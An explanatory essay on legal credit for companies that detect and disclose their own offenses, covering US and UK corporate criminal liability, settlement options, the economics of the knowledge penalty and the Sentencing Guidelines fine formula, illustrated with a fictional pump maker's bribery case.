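# Credit for companies that detect and disclose their own offenses, and its possible use for dangerous AI findings

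## Corporate criminal liability and the ways a case can end

In the United States and the United Kingdom, a court can convict and fine a company separately from the people who work there. Prosecutors and judges in both countries give a company credit, meaning lighter treatment, if it tried to prevent the offense, or found it through its own checks and reported it. Credit can mean a smaller fine, an agreement in place of a conviction, or no charge. Governments offer it largely because a company's auditors and employees can see things that investigators would never find. Similar rewards might suit AI developers, whose own tests can show that a model is dangerous even when nobody has broken a law.

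Harrow Pumps, a fictional American maker of industrial pumps, has a written ban on bribery. A regional sales manager who is short of his bonus target pays $300,000 to a "consultant" abroad. The consultant passes the money to an official, and Harrow wins a state contract that earns it $4 million in profit. A year later, an internal auditor sampling invoices notices that the consultant has no office, no staff and no record of any work. Nobody outside the company knows about the payments.

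### How an employee's crime becomes the company's

Harrow's legal problem began with the payment, a year before the audit. US federal courts apply a doctrine called respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), under which an employer answers for what its people do at work. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the internal guidance prosecutors follow in corporate cases, sets out the test. Prosecutors must show that the employee acted within the scope of his duties and meant, at least in part, to benefit the company. A junior employee or an outside agent can make the company guilty just as a director can.

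The rule has applied to crimes for more than a century. In *New York Central R.R. v. United States* (1909), the Supreme Court reviewed the convictions of a railroad and its assistant traffic manager for paying rebates to the American Sugar Refining Company. The rebates cut the price of shipping below the railroad's posted rate, which a federal statute forbade. The railroad argued that Congress had no authority to impute a crime to a corporation, according to Quimbee's case brief, *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States*. The Court rejected that argument.

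Later courts have read the test broadly. The Department of Justice cites a 1985 case in which a medical laboratory company argued that a subsidiary's employee had acted to advance his own career. The appeals court upheld the conviction because his promotion depended on the company's success, which meant he was acting partly to benefit the company. It added that the company need not actually benefit, as long as the employee intended it to. A company policy against the conduct is not a defense either, and courts have convicted companies whose employees disobeyed express instructions.

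So neither the written ban nor the manager's interest in his bonus gives Harrow a defense. The one real limit is that a company isn't liable for the crimes of an employee who acts purely for himself or against its interests. If the manager had made up the consultant to steal the $300,000, Harrow would be his victim and have committed no crime. The invoices would look much the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell from the paperwork whether Harrow is a culprit or a victim, and someone has to decide whether to investigate.

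The manager is liable in his own right whatever happens to Harrow. Prosecutors have standing instructions not to let a deal with a company shield individuals, outside extraordinary circumstances and the separate antitrust leniency program. In *Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (2012) makes an economic case for pursuing both, finding that the state generally needs individual and corporate liability together to deter corporate crime as well as it can.

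A rule this broad makes many more companies guilty than prosecutors could sensibly charge. *A context for evaluating Department of Justice policy* (Hasnas, 2014) points out that it leaves federal prosecutors to decide when to bring a case against the organization as a whole. The Department of Justice sets no presumption for or against charging. It lists eleven factors, including the seriousness of the offense, how far up the company it went, the state of the compliance program, any voluntary disclosure, and the harm a prosecution would do to blameless employees and shareholders. In most cases no single factor is decisive. Companies receive credit mainly through this discretion, because a good compliance program is not a defense under US law.

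### Senior managers and "failure to prevent" in the UK

British law started from a much narrower rule. A company was criminally liable only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offense, which in a large firm meant a few people at the top. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability*, companies became liable on December 26, 2023 for economic crimes that their senior managers commit, and Parliament has now extended that test to every criminal offense.

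The extension is section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026. If a senior manager commits an offense while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the organization commits it too. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in running them. According to Mondaq, prosecutors do not have to show that the organization authorized the conduct or knew about it.

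The British rule still covers fewer people's acts than the American one, but it is wider in that section 250 does not require the manager to have meant to benefit the company. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) warns that a company can be liable even where it is the victim of its own senior manager's offense, which the American test rules out.

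Harrow's regional sales manager may well be too junior for section 250 to apply, so a British prosecutor would probably turn to the "failure to prevent" offenses, which cover bribery, the facilitation of tax evasion and, for large organizations, fraud. Under these, an organization is guilty when an employee, agent or other person acting for it commits the underlying crime, whatever that person's rank, unless it had proper procedures in place to prevent it. Baker McKenzie's *The new senior manager test* (2026) says that many companies already have robust compliance programs because these offenses have spread. Section 250 offers no such defense, so a company is exposed however good its compliance framework is, as Hargreaves stresses in *Section 250* (2026).

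### Five endings

A US federal case against Harrow could end in any of five ways, which the table lists from the most severe to the least.

| Ending | Who decides | The court's part | What the public sees | What the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction at trial | Prosecutors charge; a jury or judge finds guilt | Runs the trial and sets the sentence | Charge, trial and judgment | Fine, restitution and any forfeiture |
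| Guilty plea | Prosecutors and company agree terms | Accepts or rejects the plea, then sentences | Charge, agreement and admitted facts | Much the same as after a trial |
| Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) | Prosecutors and company | Pauses the trial clock; cannot rewrite the terms | Charge, agreement and statement of facts | Usually a penalty, plus gains and restitution |
| Non-prosecution agreement (NPA) | Prosecutors and company | Normally none | Agreement and statement of facts | Usually a penalty, plus gains and restitution |
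| Declination under Justice Department policy | Prosecutors | None | A letter giving the decision | Gains and restitution, but no criminal fine |

A guilty plea convicts a company without a trial. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to seek a plea to the most serious offense they can readily prove, and to put enough facts on the record that the company cannot later claim it was innocent. A conviction by plea or at trial can also lead to debarment, an agency's decision to exclude the company from government contracts or from programs such as federal health care. Debarment would hurt some companies more than the fine. If the crime was a fraud on the government, prosecutors may not bargain away an agency's power to debar the company.

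Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the government files a charge, suspends it, and drops it if the company keeps to agreed terms for a set period. A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) is a similar contract with no charge on file. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *United States v. Fokker Services B.V.*, prosecutors came to favor DPAs after thousands of innocent workers lost their jobs in the prosecution of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. The Department of Justice describes both agreements as a middle ground between declining to prosecute a company and convicting it. It publishes them on its website unless circumstances are exceptional.

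American judges have little say over a DPA. They are involved because the Speedy Trial Act requires a trial to begin within 70 days of the charge, so the parties need a judge to suspend the deadline, as Crowell & Moring's *Courts Can Bark But Can't Bite* explains. Fokker Services, an aerospace company, had disclosed possible violations of US sanctions and export controls and agreed to an 18-month DPA, but the trial judge refused to suspend the deadline. Justia's *United States v. Fokker Servs. B.V* (2016) reports that an appeals court reversed him in 2016, holding that a judge may not refuse on the ground that the government should have brought different charges or charged different people. A judge may still check that the agreement really gives the company a chance to show it can obey the law and is not a pretext for delay. Skadden's *DC Circuit Affirms Primacy of Prosecutorial Discretion*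 (2016) distinguishes charging, which belongs to the executive, from sentencing, which does not. In the UK, by contrast, a DPA has no effect until a judge approves it.

Boeing's case passed through several of these stages. Two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a DPA the same day. They alleged that two employees had misled the aviation regulator about a flight-control system. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) sets out what followed. In May 2024 the Department told the court that Boeing had breached the DPA by failing to design and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 the trial judge, Reed O'Connor, rejected the plea agreement, as judges may. In May 2025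 the two sides signed an NPA instead.

That NPA did need a court, because a charge was already pending and federal rules let prosecutors drop a filed charge only with the judge's leave. O'Connor, who had turned down the earlier plea, gave leave in November 2025. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he said he had no authority to reject this deal, even though he thought it failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe. The victims' families appealed and lost in March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that the statute on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal, and it left open whether courts can ever set aside a DPA or an NPA.

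A declination is a decision not to charge. Prosecutors decline many cases for ordinary reasons, such as weak evidence, usually without an announcement or a payment. The declinations relevant here are rewards that companies can earn under a policy that the Department of Justice extended to nearly all its corporate criminal cases on March 10, 2026. One of the first went to Bosch, the German engineering group, over sales to a Chinese company subject to US export restrictions. Bosch had reported the matter itself and agreed to give up $11,430,098 in profits, according to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination*. The decision is a public letter to Bosch's outside lawyers, the Department of Justice's *Robert Bosch GmbH* (2026).

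### What the company pays

A fine is punishment. The other payments have different purposes, and a company that escapes the fine may still owe them.

In forfeiture, the government takes property that came from a crime or helped someone commit it. In disgorgement, a wrongdoer gives up the profits of its wrongdoing. The two overlap so much that the Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* treats them as a single item, which a company must pay even when prosecutors decline to charge it. Restitution compensates victims for their losses. After a declination, Harrow would have to pay the $4 million profit plus whatever it owed to anyone the bribe had harmed, such as a foreign government that overpaid for pumps. A conviction would add a fine to those payments.

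Some endings also require the company to pay for a compliance monitor, an independent outsider who checks whether it is fixing the weaknesses that let the crime happen. The Department of Justice says prosecutors should not impose monitors as a punishment, and has been using them less. Debevoise & Plimpton's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) notes that a company that reports its own misconduct and fully cooperates will not have to accept one. Boeing's NPA did not require a monitor. Fortune (2025) reported that the company agreed to pay or invest $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for the families, and safety and quality measures, and that it could choose its own compliance consultant.

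### Preventing, detecting and disclosing

A company can be good at preventing, detecting or disclosing offenses and bad at the other two, although compliance departments tend to speak of all three together. At Harrow, different people make the decisions about each, at different times.

Prevention measures apply before a payment is made. Harrow had only the written ban, but it could also have required a second signature before any new consultant was paid, which might have stopped the manager. Detection is the company's own discovery of what prevention missed. Harrow did better at this, because it paid an auditor to sample invoices. So far the auditor has found only a consultant who seems not to exist, and Harrow must now choose between investigating, which may prove a bribe, and quietly noting the finding in the file.

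Once a company finds an offense, it must then decide whether to disclose it. Harrow could fire the manager, tighten its controls and say nothing, since federal law places no general duty on a company to report its own crimes, though particular regulations and contracts may. Or it could report the offense to prosecutors, who would then choose among the five endings.

Each of these acts earns credit in its own way. The Department of Justice tells prosecutors to assess the company's compliance program, which covers both preventing and detecting offenses, as it stood at the time of the offense and as it stands when they decide on charges. They weigh disclosure separately from the program and from later cooperation with the investigation, so a company can report promptly and still lose credit by holding back documents. A reward for disclosure alone would give no credit for the auditor's search,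 even though a company that never samples its invoices will rarely have anything to disclose.

It is still unclear whether the credit makes looking worthwhile. If Harrow had not read the invoices, the bribe might never have come to light. By reading them, it may have taken on extra liability, a knowledge penalty, that a less curious company would have escaped. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that the most widely applicable regime sets high penalties and reduces them for companies that police themselves. Even a company that did everything right would still pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a crime that did $1 million of harm and had a one-in-four chance of discovery, that is $4 million. They concluded that the federal Sentencing Guidelines of the time did not give companies adequate reason to monitor, investigate and report. Prosecutors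 have since made much more generous offers. But if Harrow's auditor asks for money to check another two hundred consultants next year, the board will want to know whether a company that finds and reports a bribe ends up better off than one that never looked.

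## Why finding out can cost a company more than not looking

The Coors Brewing Company once paid for a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado. The review found that beer spilled during manufacturing was releasing harmful and illegal amounts of ethanol into the air. Coors disclosed this, and the state's health department used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. According to *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000), the department would never have known about the violations if Coors hadn't investigated.

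Coors had run into the knowledge penalty, because its expected bill was higher after looking and finding a problem than if it had never looked. An expected bill is the size of the bill multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a company never looks, a regulator, a journalist or an angry employee might still find the problem, so its expected bill isn't zero, but it may be much smaller.

### Where the extra cost comes from

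An investigation can hurt a company most directly by raising the chance that its offense is exposed. It creates memos and test results, and employees learn what is in them. Arlen and Kraakman point out that prosecutors who suspect something can subpoena these records, and that a company can't refuse by invoking the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination. Some statutes offer bounties for reporting wrongdoing, and others make managers personally liable for keeping quiet about certain violations. In one case Arlen and Kraakman cite, the government used the trading records of an investment firm, Princeton Newport, to identify a suspect employee, and later used the firm's documents and its recordings of traders' phone calls.

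Private litigants want the same records. A lawyer quoted by Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that an environmental audit gives regulators, prosecutors and citizen groups a "paper trail" that can lead to cleanup costs as well as fines.

Findings can also prove what the company knew. In Harrow's case, the auditor's discovery adds nothing on that point, because the sales manager intended to pay a bribe and American law already treats his intent as the company's. Findings matter more where nobody had a guilty mind. A brewery may release ethanol for years without anyone realizing it, but once the audit report arrives, every further day of emissions is a knowing violation. Prosecutors can then allege intent or recklessness, and the penalty for continuing goes up. Pfaff and Sanchirico note that the criminal policy of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) punished a company more severely if it knew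 about a harm and didn't fix it. A company that looks may therefore have to choose between making an expensive repair and committing a worse offense by delaying it.

### How strict liability can discourage policing

Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, argued that large fines may lead companies to monitor their employees less when liability is strict, meaning that the company pays for an employee's crime however hard it tried to stop it. Monitoring lowers the company's expected fines by deterring some offenders, but it also raises them by making the authorities more likely to learn of the crimes that still happen.

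Arlen and Kraakman later restated the argument with an example. If a company doesn't monitor, five employees commit an offense, and each offense has a one-in-five chance of detection. If it does monitor, only three employees offend, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. If the fine for each detected offense is F, the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 × F = F in fines without monitoring and 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with it, plus the cost of the monitoring. Monitoring therefore prevents two offenses but raises the company's expected fines by 50%. Raising the fine widens the gap. At $1 million an offense, monitoring adds $500,000 to the expected fines, and at $10 million it adds $5 million.

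With different numbers, the company has some reason to monitor, but too little. In a second version of the example, monitoring cuts the number of offenders to two and the chance of detection is one in three, so expected fines fall to two-thirds of F. Suppose each offense does $1 million of harm and the fine is $3 million. Monitoring prevents three offenses, and so $3 million of harm, but lowers the company's expected fines by only $1 million. The company would turn down a $2 million monitoring program even though the program would prevent more harm than it cost. A fine of $9 million would make the drop in expected fines equal to the harm prevented, but the company would then expect to pay $3 million for every offense that did $1 million of harm, and it might shrink a useful business to avoid the risk.

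Strict liability works much better for prevention than for detection. If Harrow had required a second signature on payments to new consultants, there would have been fewer bribes, and prosecutors would have been no more likely to learn of the rest. The problem arises only with measures that reveal offenses, such as sampling invoices.

Even a company that promises to monitor has a reason not to follow through. Arlen and Kraakman give the case of a brokerage that says it tapes its brokers' calls and reviews the tapes. If the brokers believe it, they are already deterred, so reviewing the tapes can only cost the firm money and reveal offenses it will have to pay for. In the five-employee example, a company whose employees believe it will monitor them expects fines of 0.6F if it quietly skips the monitoring and 1.5F if it goes ahead. Employees can see this too, so they may not believe the company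 will monitor them.

### High fines with a discount for policing

Arlen and Kraakman favored discounted penalties in most settings. These hold a company responsible for both its employee's offense and its own failure to police. A company that didn't police properly pays a high default sanction. If it did police properly, it pays only what they call the residual sanction, which is the harm divided by the probability of detection.

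The division makes up for the offenses that nobody catches. In the five-employee example, good policing exposes half of all offenses, so the residual sanction for an offense that does $1 million of harm is $1 million divided by one-half, or $2 million.

The default sanction has to be high enough to make a company both monitor for offenses and report the ones it finds. Before any offense, a company that chooses to monitor expects to pay $3 million in residual sanctions (three offenses, each with a one-in-two chance of costing $2 million) plus the cost of monitoring. If it doesn't monitor, it expects to pay one default sanction (five offenses, each with a one-in-five chance of incurring it). The default must therefore be at least $3 million plus the cost of monitoring. Once the company has found an offense, reporting it costs a certain $2 million, while the expected cost of hiding it is the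 default sanction multiplied by the chance that the government finds out anyway. In the example that chance is 80%, so a default of $2.5 million would be enough to make the company report. If the chance were only 20%, the default would have to be $10 million.

Prosecutors and judges can't calculate these sums precisely. They would need to know the probability of detection with and without good policing, and nobody knows how many crimes go undetected. Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge this burden and warn that an offense that has already been caught will look easier to catch than it was. They reply that the default sanction needn't be exact as long as it is high enough and courts can tell good policing from bad. If courts often misjudge policing, a very high default sanction will lead companies to monitor wastefully.

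They also considered keeping a company's findings out of evidence. At least 18 states had some form of legal privilege for environmental audits by the end of 1996. A privilege removes much of the risk of looking, but it also shields the employees who broke the law, since prosecutors can't use the audit against them. The government would also catch fewer companies, so it would have to impose enormous fines on those it did catch, and some couldn't pay.

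In a 2013 Corporate Crime Reporter interview, *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, Arlen said that the deferred prosecution and non-prosecution agreements prosecutors now offer "took our basic idea and do everything in one place." She and Kraakman had proposed that a company that did everything right should avoid criminal liability but still pay civil penalties, so that it couldn't keep the profits of a crime by confessing to it. People disagree about whether prosecutors now ask for too little.

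### Confessing is a different decision from investigating

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) also studied confession on its own, in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. In their model, people who have done something harmful can either report it and face a guaranteed sanction, or stay silent and risk a larger one. They will report if the guaranteed sanction is no more than the larger one multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the larger sanction is 100 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, they will report when the guaranteed sanction is 10 or less.

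If the state sets the penalty for confessing at exactly 10, it loses no deterrence, because someone deciding whether to commit the offense expects to pay 10 either way. It also saves the cost of tracking down everyone who confesses. When detection is unlikely, the discount has to be very large, in this case 90%. A 50% discount persuades only people who think they have at least an even chance of getting caught, a weakness that Arlen and Kraakman saw in the Sentencing Guidelines of the 1990s. Arlen told Corporate Crime Reporter that outside lawyers often advise companies against reporting because the government probably won't find out.

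In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people already know what they did, though the paper mentions in passing that a company may not realize a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. Pfaff and Sanchirico built their model around a company in that position. The company has to pay for an investigation before it can fix or disclose anything, and the investigation makes the regulator more likely to discover a violation.

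Suppose a violation does $1 million of harm, and the regulator has a 15% chance of detecting it if the company hasn't investigated and a 30% chance if it has. If the regulator wants companies that know about a violation to fix it whenever the repair costs less than the harm, it will set the fine at about $3.33 million, so that the expected fine equals the $1 million of harm. But a company that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $500,000. If it investigates and finds a problem too expensive to be worth fixing, its expected fine doubles. If it finds one that is cheap to fix, it saves only $500,000 in expected fines, while the public is spared $1 million of harm. Both effects make companies investigate too little. A negligence rule, under which a company pays only for harms it should have fixed, removes only the first effect.

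A regulator could remove the disincentive to investigate by fining companies that investigated $3.33 million and companies that didn't $6.67 million, so that both face an expected fine of $1 million. But regulators can seldom tell how hard a company looked. Arlen opposes letting companies off merely for having a compliance program, partly because such programs are "all too easy to fake." Because a company's effort is hard to observe directly, Pfaff and Sanchirico suggested three indirect signs of it.

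The regulator could also base the fine on how it caught the company. Investigations produce documents, so the fine could be lower when the evidence includes a revealing document. In the article's example, 70% of the investigating companies that get caught are caught with such a document, against 20% of the others. A fine of four-thirds of the harm with a document, and eight times the harm without one, gives both kinds of company an expected fine equal to the harm. (The article prints the lower figure as one-third, but its own probabilities require four-thirds.) A prosecutor would ordinarily treat an incriminating memo in nearly the opposite way.

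Disclosure is another sign that a company has looked, since it can't disclose what it hasn't found. The regulator charges companies that disclose an amount equal to the harm, and sets the fine for all others high enough that not looking has the same expected cost. But a company might confess only to minor violations in the hope that the regulator will look less closely for serious ones. The remaining proposal, called inverse negligence, adds a fine for any harm that the company would have fixed if it had known about it.

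The EPA's 1995 audit policy gave companies a small reward for looking for violations. If a company found a violation through systematic auditing, the EPA waived the entire part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness. If the company found it some other way, the EPA waived 75% of that part. In both cases, the company had to disclose the violation promptly and correct it.

### A worked example

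A numerical example shows how rewarding confession differs from rewarding investigation. The figures below are illustrative and can be read in any currency.

If a company doesn't look for misconduct that has taken place, there is a 10% chance that outsiders will discover it, at a cost of 100, so the expected cost is 10. If the company finds the misconduct and conceals it, the chance of discovery rises to 20% and the cost to 150, so the expected cost is 30. The difference of 20 is the knowledge penalty without any credit. The higher chance of discovery raises the expected cost from 10 to 20, and the heavier sanction raises it from 20 to 30.

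Now suppose the company discloses at a total cost of R, which includes everything it still has to pay after receiving credit. This leaves out, for now, the cost of looking and any savings from stopping the harm early.

| Cost of disclosure (R) | A company that already knows | A company deciding whether to look |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Discloses, since 5 is less than 30 | Looks, since 5 is less than 10 |
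| 20 | Discloses, since 20 is less than 30 | Doesn't look, since 20 is more than 10 |
| 40 | Conceals, since 40 is more than 30 | Doesn't look, since even concealing would cost 30 |

A company that already knows of an offense will disclose it if R is below 30, but a company that doesn't know will look only if R is below 10. An R between 10 and 30 therefore encourages disclosure but not investigation. Prosecutors could easily miss this, because at an R of 20 they would still receive plenty of disclosures from companies that had stumbled on misconduct or heard about it from an employee. The policy would appear to be working, even though companies that had decided not to look would disclose nothing.

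Looking also costs money, and most searches find nothing. Suppose a search costs 1 and has a 10% chance of finding misconduct. The company pays for ten searches, on average, for each one that succeeds, so every discovery really costs it 10. On the other side, finding misconduct early may let the company stop a loss or avoid a larger claim later. Putting these together, the company looks only if

R < 10 + savings − (cost of looking ÷ chance of finding something).

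The savings are those from each discovery.

| Cost of looking | Chance of finding something | Savings | Company looks if R is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | 50% | 15 | 23 |

In the third row the threshold falls to zero. Even a complete pardon wouldn't make the search worthwhile, because the company would be spending money to look for trouble it probably doesn't have. With a 50% chance of finding something, however, savings above 22 would justify the search even for a company that planned to conceal the result. Savings might be that large if employees are stealing from the company or a leak gets more expensive every month, but this is less likely if the offense is a single bribe that someone paid last year.

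None of these additions changes the threshold of 30. By the time a company is deciding whether to disclose, it has already paid for the search and found the misconduct, and it can usually stop the harm whether or not it tells anyone. A discount can therefore be large enough to persuade a company to disclose misconduct it has found without giving companies a reason to fund audits.

### When the law punishes ignorance

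The example may understate the legal risk of refusing to look. Under the American criminal law doctrine of willful blindness, a person who believes that something is very probably true, and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it, counts as knowing it. Under the Sentencing Guidelines, an executive's willful ignorance also counts against the company. In Britain, a company accused of a "failure to prevent" offense may struggle to show that it had the procedures required for a defense if it never checked its agents.

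These rules make ignorance more expensive, but the example suggests they don't make it expensive enough. Suppose courts punished companies that hadn't looked as severely as those that knew and concealed, so that either would lose 150 if caught. With a 10% chance of being caught, not looking would have an expected cost of 15. The threshold for looking would rise from 10 to 15, still below a disclosure cost of 20. The sanctions would be equal, but a company that hadn't looked would still be less likely to be caught, because it would have no file for anyone to find. At an R of 20, the sanction for not looking would have to exceed 200, more than the sanction for a cover-up. Inverse negligence and a high default sanction both work by making ignorance this expensive, but the law more often reserves its heaviest penalties for people who knew.

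Willful blindness also requires suspicion. Before the audit, nobody at Harrow's head office had any reason to think the consultant was fake, and a company that spends little on auditing isn't avoiding any particular fact. But the auditor then noticed that the consultant had no office or staff. If Harrow closes the file now, a prosecutor could use the auditor's note to argue that the company chose not to know. The doctrine therefore gives companies a good reason to follow up warning signs, but a much weaker reason to run the routine checks that produce them. Finding one fake consultant may also make it harder for Harrow's board to justify ignoring its other consultants in the same region.

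If the government detected more offenses, not looking would cost companies more, and no one would have to prove why a company hadn't looked. NYU's *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) argues that governments can deter crime only if they reliably detect and sanction most of the individuals and companies that commit it. In the example, if outsiders discovered 25% of such misconduct instead of 10%, not looking would cost an expected 25. A company that could disclose for 20 would then have a reason to look, provided the search was cheap.

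## Sentencing credit for an effective compliance program

Chapter Eight of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which covers companies and other organizations, took effect on November 1, 1991. Under it, a convicted company gets a lower fine if it had an effective compliance and ethics program when the crime happened, and a still lower one if it also reported the crime. The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, writes the Guidelines, and federal judges consult them after a conviction. Judges have been free to depart from the Guidelines since a 2005 Supreme Court decision, but they remain influential.

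The formula for the fine covers bribery, fraud, money laundering, price-fixing and tax crimes, among others. It doesn't cover environmental crimes, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* explains, so a company convicted over pollution like the ethanol at Coors couldn't count on a fixed reduction. The formula also doesn't help a business that exists mainly to commit crimes, because the judge fines such a business everything it owns.

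### The seven requirements

The Guidelines define an effective program in section 8B2.1. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime and promote a culture of obeying the law. At a minimum, that means:

1. The company sets standards and internal controls that can reduce the likelihood of crime.
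2. The board understands and oversees the program, a senior executive answers for it, and the person who runs it day to day has adequate resources and direct access to the board.
3. The company makes reasonable efforts to keep people with a known or discoverable history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority.
4. It trains its directors, managers and employees and, where appropriate, its outside agents.
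5. It monitors and audits to detect crime, evaluates the program periodically, and gives staff a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation.
6. It rewards people for following the program, and disciplines those who commit crimes or fail to take reasonable steps to prevent or detect them.
7. When it finds a crime, it responds appropriately and changes the program to prevent a repeat.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes it is most at risk of committing. If its salespeople can set their own prices, for example, it needs procedures to catch price-fixing. Small companies can be less formal, and a manager who regularly walks around and watches the work may be doing enough monitoring.

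A crime doesn't prove that the program was ineffective, although a second similar crime raises doubts. Harrow's written ban on bribery and its auditor who sampled invoices probably aren't enough. The auditor helps with the fifth requirement, but Harrow would also need evidence that it met the others, such as training and board oversight. A program that meets only four of the seven requirements gets no partial credit in the score, though a judge can consider partial efforts when choosing a fine within the final range.

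### From the base fine to the final range

The calculation starts with a base fine, which reflects how serious the offense was. It is normally the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table, the company's gain, and the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table converts an "offense level," which other chapters of the Guidelines determine, into dollars. In the 2025 manual, the amounts run from $8,500 at level 6 or below to $150 million at level 38 or above. Some crimes, including bribery, have special instructions for setting the base fine.

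The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) included inflation adjustments that took effect on November 1, 2026. PolicyRisk's *Sentencing Commission Refines Federal Punishment Rules for Clarity* reports that the lowest amount in the fine table rose to $10,000 and the amount for offense level 16 rose from $300,000 to $400,000. When the Commission raised the table's amounts in 2015, it kept the old amounts for offenses already committed.

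Suppose Harrow's bribe has an offense level of 30. The 2025 table gives $20 million for that level, far more than the $4 million Harrow made, so $20 million is the base fine.

The judge then calculates the culpability score. Every company starts with 5 points. It gets up to 5 more if people in authority took part in the crime, condoned it or were willfully ignorant of it, and larger companies get more of these points. A recent history of similar misconduct adds 1 or 2 points, violating a court order or probation adds 1 or 2, and obstructing justice adds 3.

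An effective program takes off 3 points. The company can also earn one of three further reductions:

- 5 points if it reported the crime reasonably promptly, before a government investigation or an imminent threat of disclosure, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility.
- 2 points if it cooperated fully and accepted responsibility but didn't report in time.
- 1 point if it only accepted responsibility.

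The final score sets two multipliers, one for the bottom of the fine range and one for the top. For scores from 1 to 10, the lower multiplier is one-fifth of the score and the upper is two-fifths, so a score of 5 gives a range of one to two times the base fine. Scores above 10 count the same as 10. At zero or below, the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.2, so even a company that earned every reduction faces some fine.

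With a base fine of $20 million, the ranges are:

| Credit earned | Starting from 5 | Starting from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $20m to $40m | $40m to $80m |
| Cooperation and acceptance (2 points) | $12m to $24m | $32m to $64m |
| Program only (3 points) | $8m to $16m | $28m to $56m |
| Reporting, cooperation and acceptance (5 points) | $1m to $4m | $20m to $40m |
| Program and reporting (8 points) | $1m to $4m | $8m to $16m |

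If a company starts at a score of 5 and reports its offense, having a compliance program doesn't lower its fine range any further, because reporting has already brought its score to zero. A judge may consider a score below zero when choosing a fine within the range, but this can save the company at most $3 million. For a company that starts at 10, a program saves between $12 million and $24 million, whether or not the company also earns credit for reporting.

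The sales manager's involvement would add 2 points to Harrow's score if the company has 50 or more employees, because the Commission gives a sales manager as an example of someone with "substantial authority." With 600 employees, Harrow would have a score of 7 and a fine range of $28 million to $56 million. Reporting would lower the range to between $8 million and $16 million. The judge would also add any part of the $4 million gain that Harrow hadn't already given up through restitution or other remedies.

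### How a company loses the program credit

A company loses the 3 points if it learns of an offense and unreasonably delays reporting it. It may take a reasonable time to investigate, and it needn't report if it reasonably concludes that nobody committed an offense. But if Harrow confirmed the bribe and didn't report it, a judge couldn't give it credit for even an excellent program.

This creates a small knowledge penalty in the formula. Take two companies that start at 5, have equally good programs and earn no other credit. The first company's program misses the crime and the government finds it, so the company keeps its 3 points and faces a fine of $8 million to $16 million. The second company's program finds the crime, but the company says nothing and the government learns of it later, so the company loses them and faces a fine of $20 million to $40 million. The second company could have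 avoided the larger fine by reporting, which is what the rule is meant to make it do. But a board that expects to stay silent has a reason to prefer a program that doesn't find much.

The rules also bar the credit if a member of the company's top management, someone who runs a unit of 200 or more employees, or someone responsible for the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it. If the person had substantial authority but ranked lower, like Harrow's sales manager, the judge presumes that the program wasn't effective, and the company can try to prove otherwise. In companies with fewer than 200 employees, the judge applies this presumption, rather than the bar, when the person was in top management.

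In 2010 the Commission made an exception to both the bar and the presumption. A company can still get the credit if it meets four conditions:

- The person who runs the compliance program can go directly to the board, or to a committee of it, about possible crimes.
- The program detected the offense before anyone outside the company did, or was reasonably likely to.
- The company reported the offense promptly.
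- Nobody who runs the compliance program took part in the offense, condoned it or was willfully ignorant of it.

The formula requires the company's own program to have found the crime only in this exception. Ordinarily, a company can get the 3 points for a well-designed program that missed the offense.

A company that starts at 10 usually does so because it has at least 5,000 employees and someone in top management was involved. It then gets no program credit unless it qualifies for the exception. Since the exception requires prompt reporting, a company that qualifies will usually earn the reporting credit too and face a fine of $8 million to $16 million. If it doesn't qualify, the lowest range it can get is $20 million to $40 million. A large company can also start at 10 because managers below the top tolerated the offense throughout the business, in which case only the presumption applies.

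An individual is willfully ignorant here if they knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but did not do so. That is easier to prove than willful blindness in criminal law, which requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. If Harrow's head of finance received the auditor's note about the missing consultant and did not investigate, Harrow's score could rise from 7 to 8, and the presumption against its program could become a bar to credit. In a company with 5,000 employees, the same failure could add 5 points to the score.

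Like willful blindness, willful ignorance requires a warning sign, so a company that never sampled the invoices would not count as willfully ignorant. But it would probably fail the fifth requirement, and a judge could set its fine higher in the range because it had no effective program. If it had 50 or more employees and still had no program by the time of sentencing, the judge would have to put it on probation.

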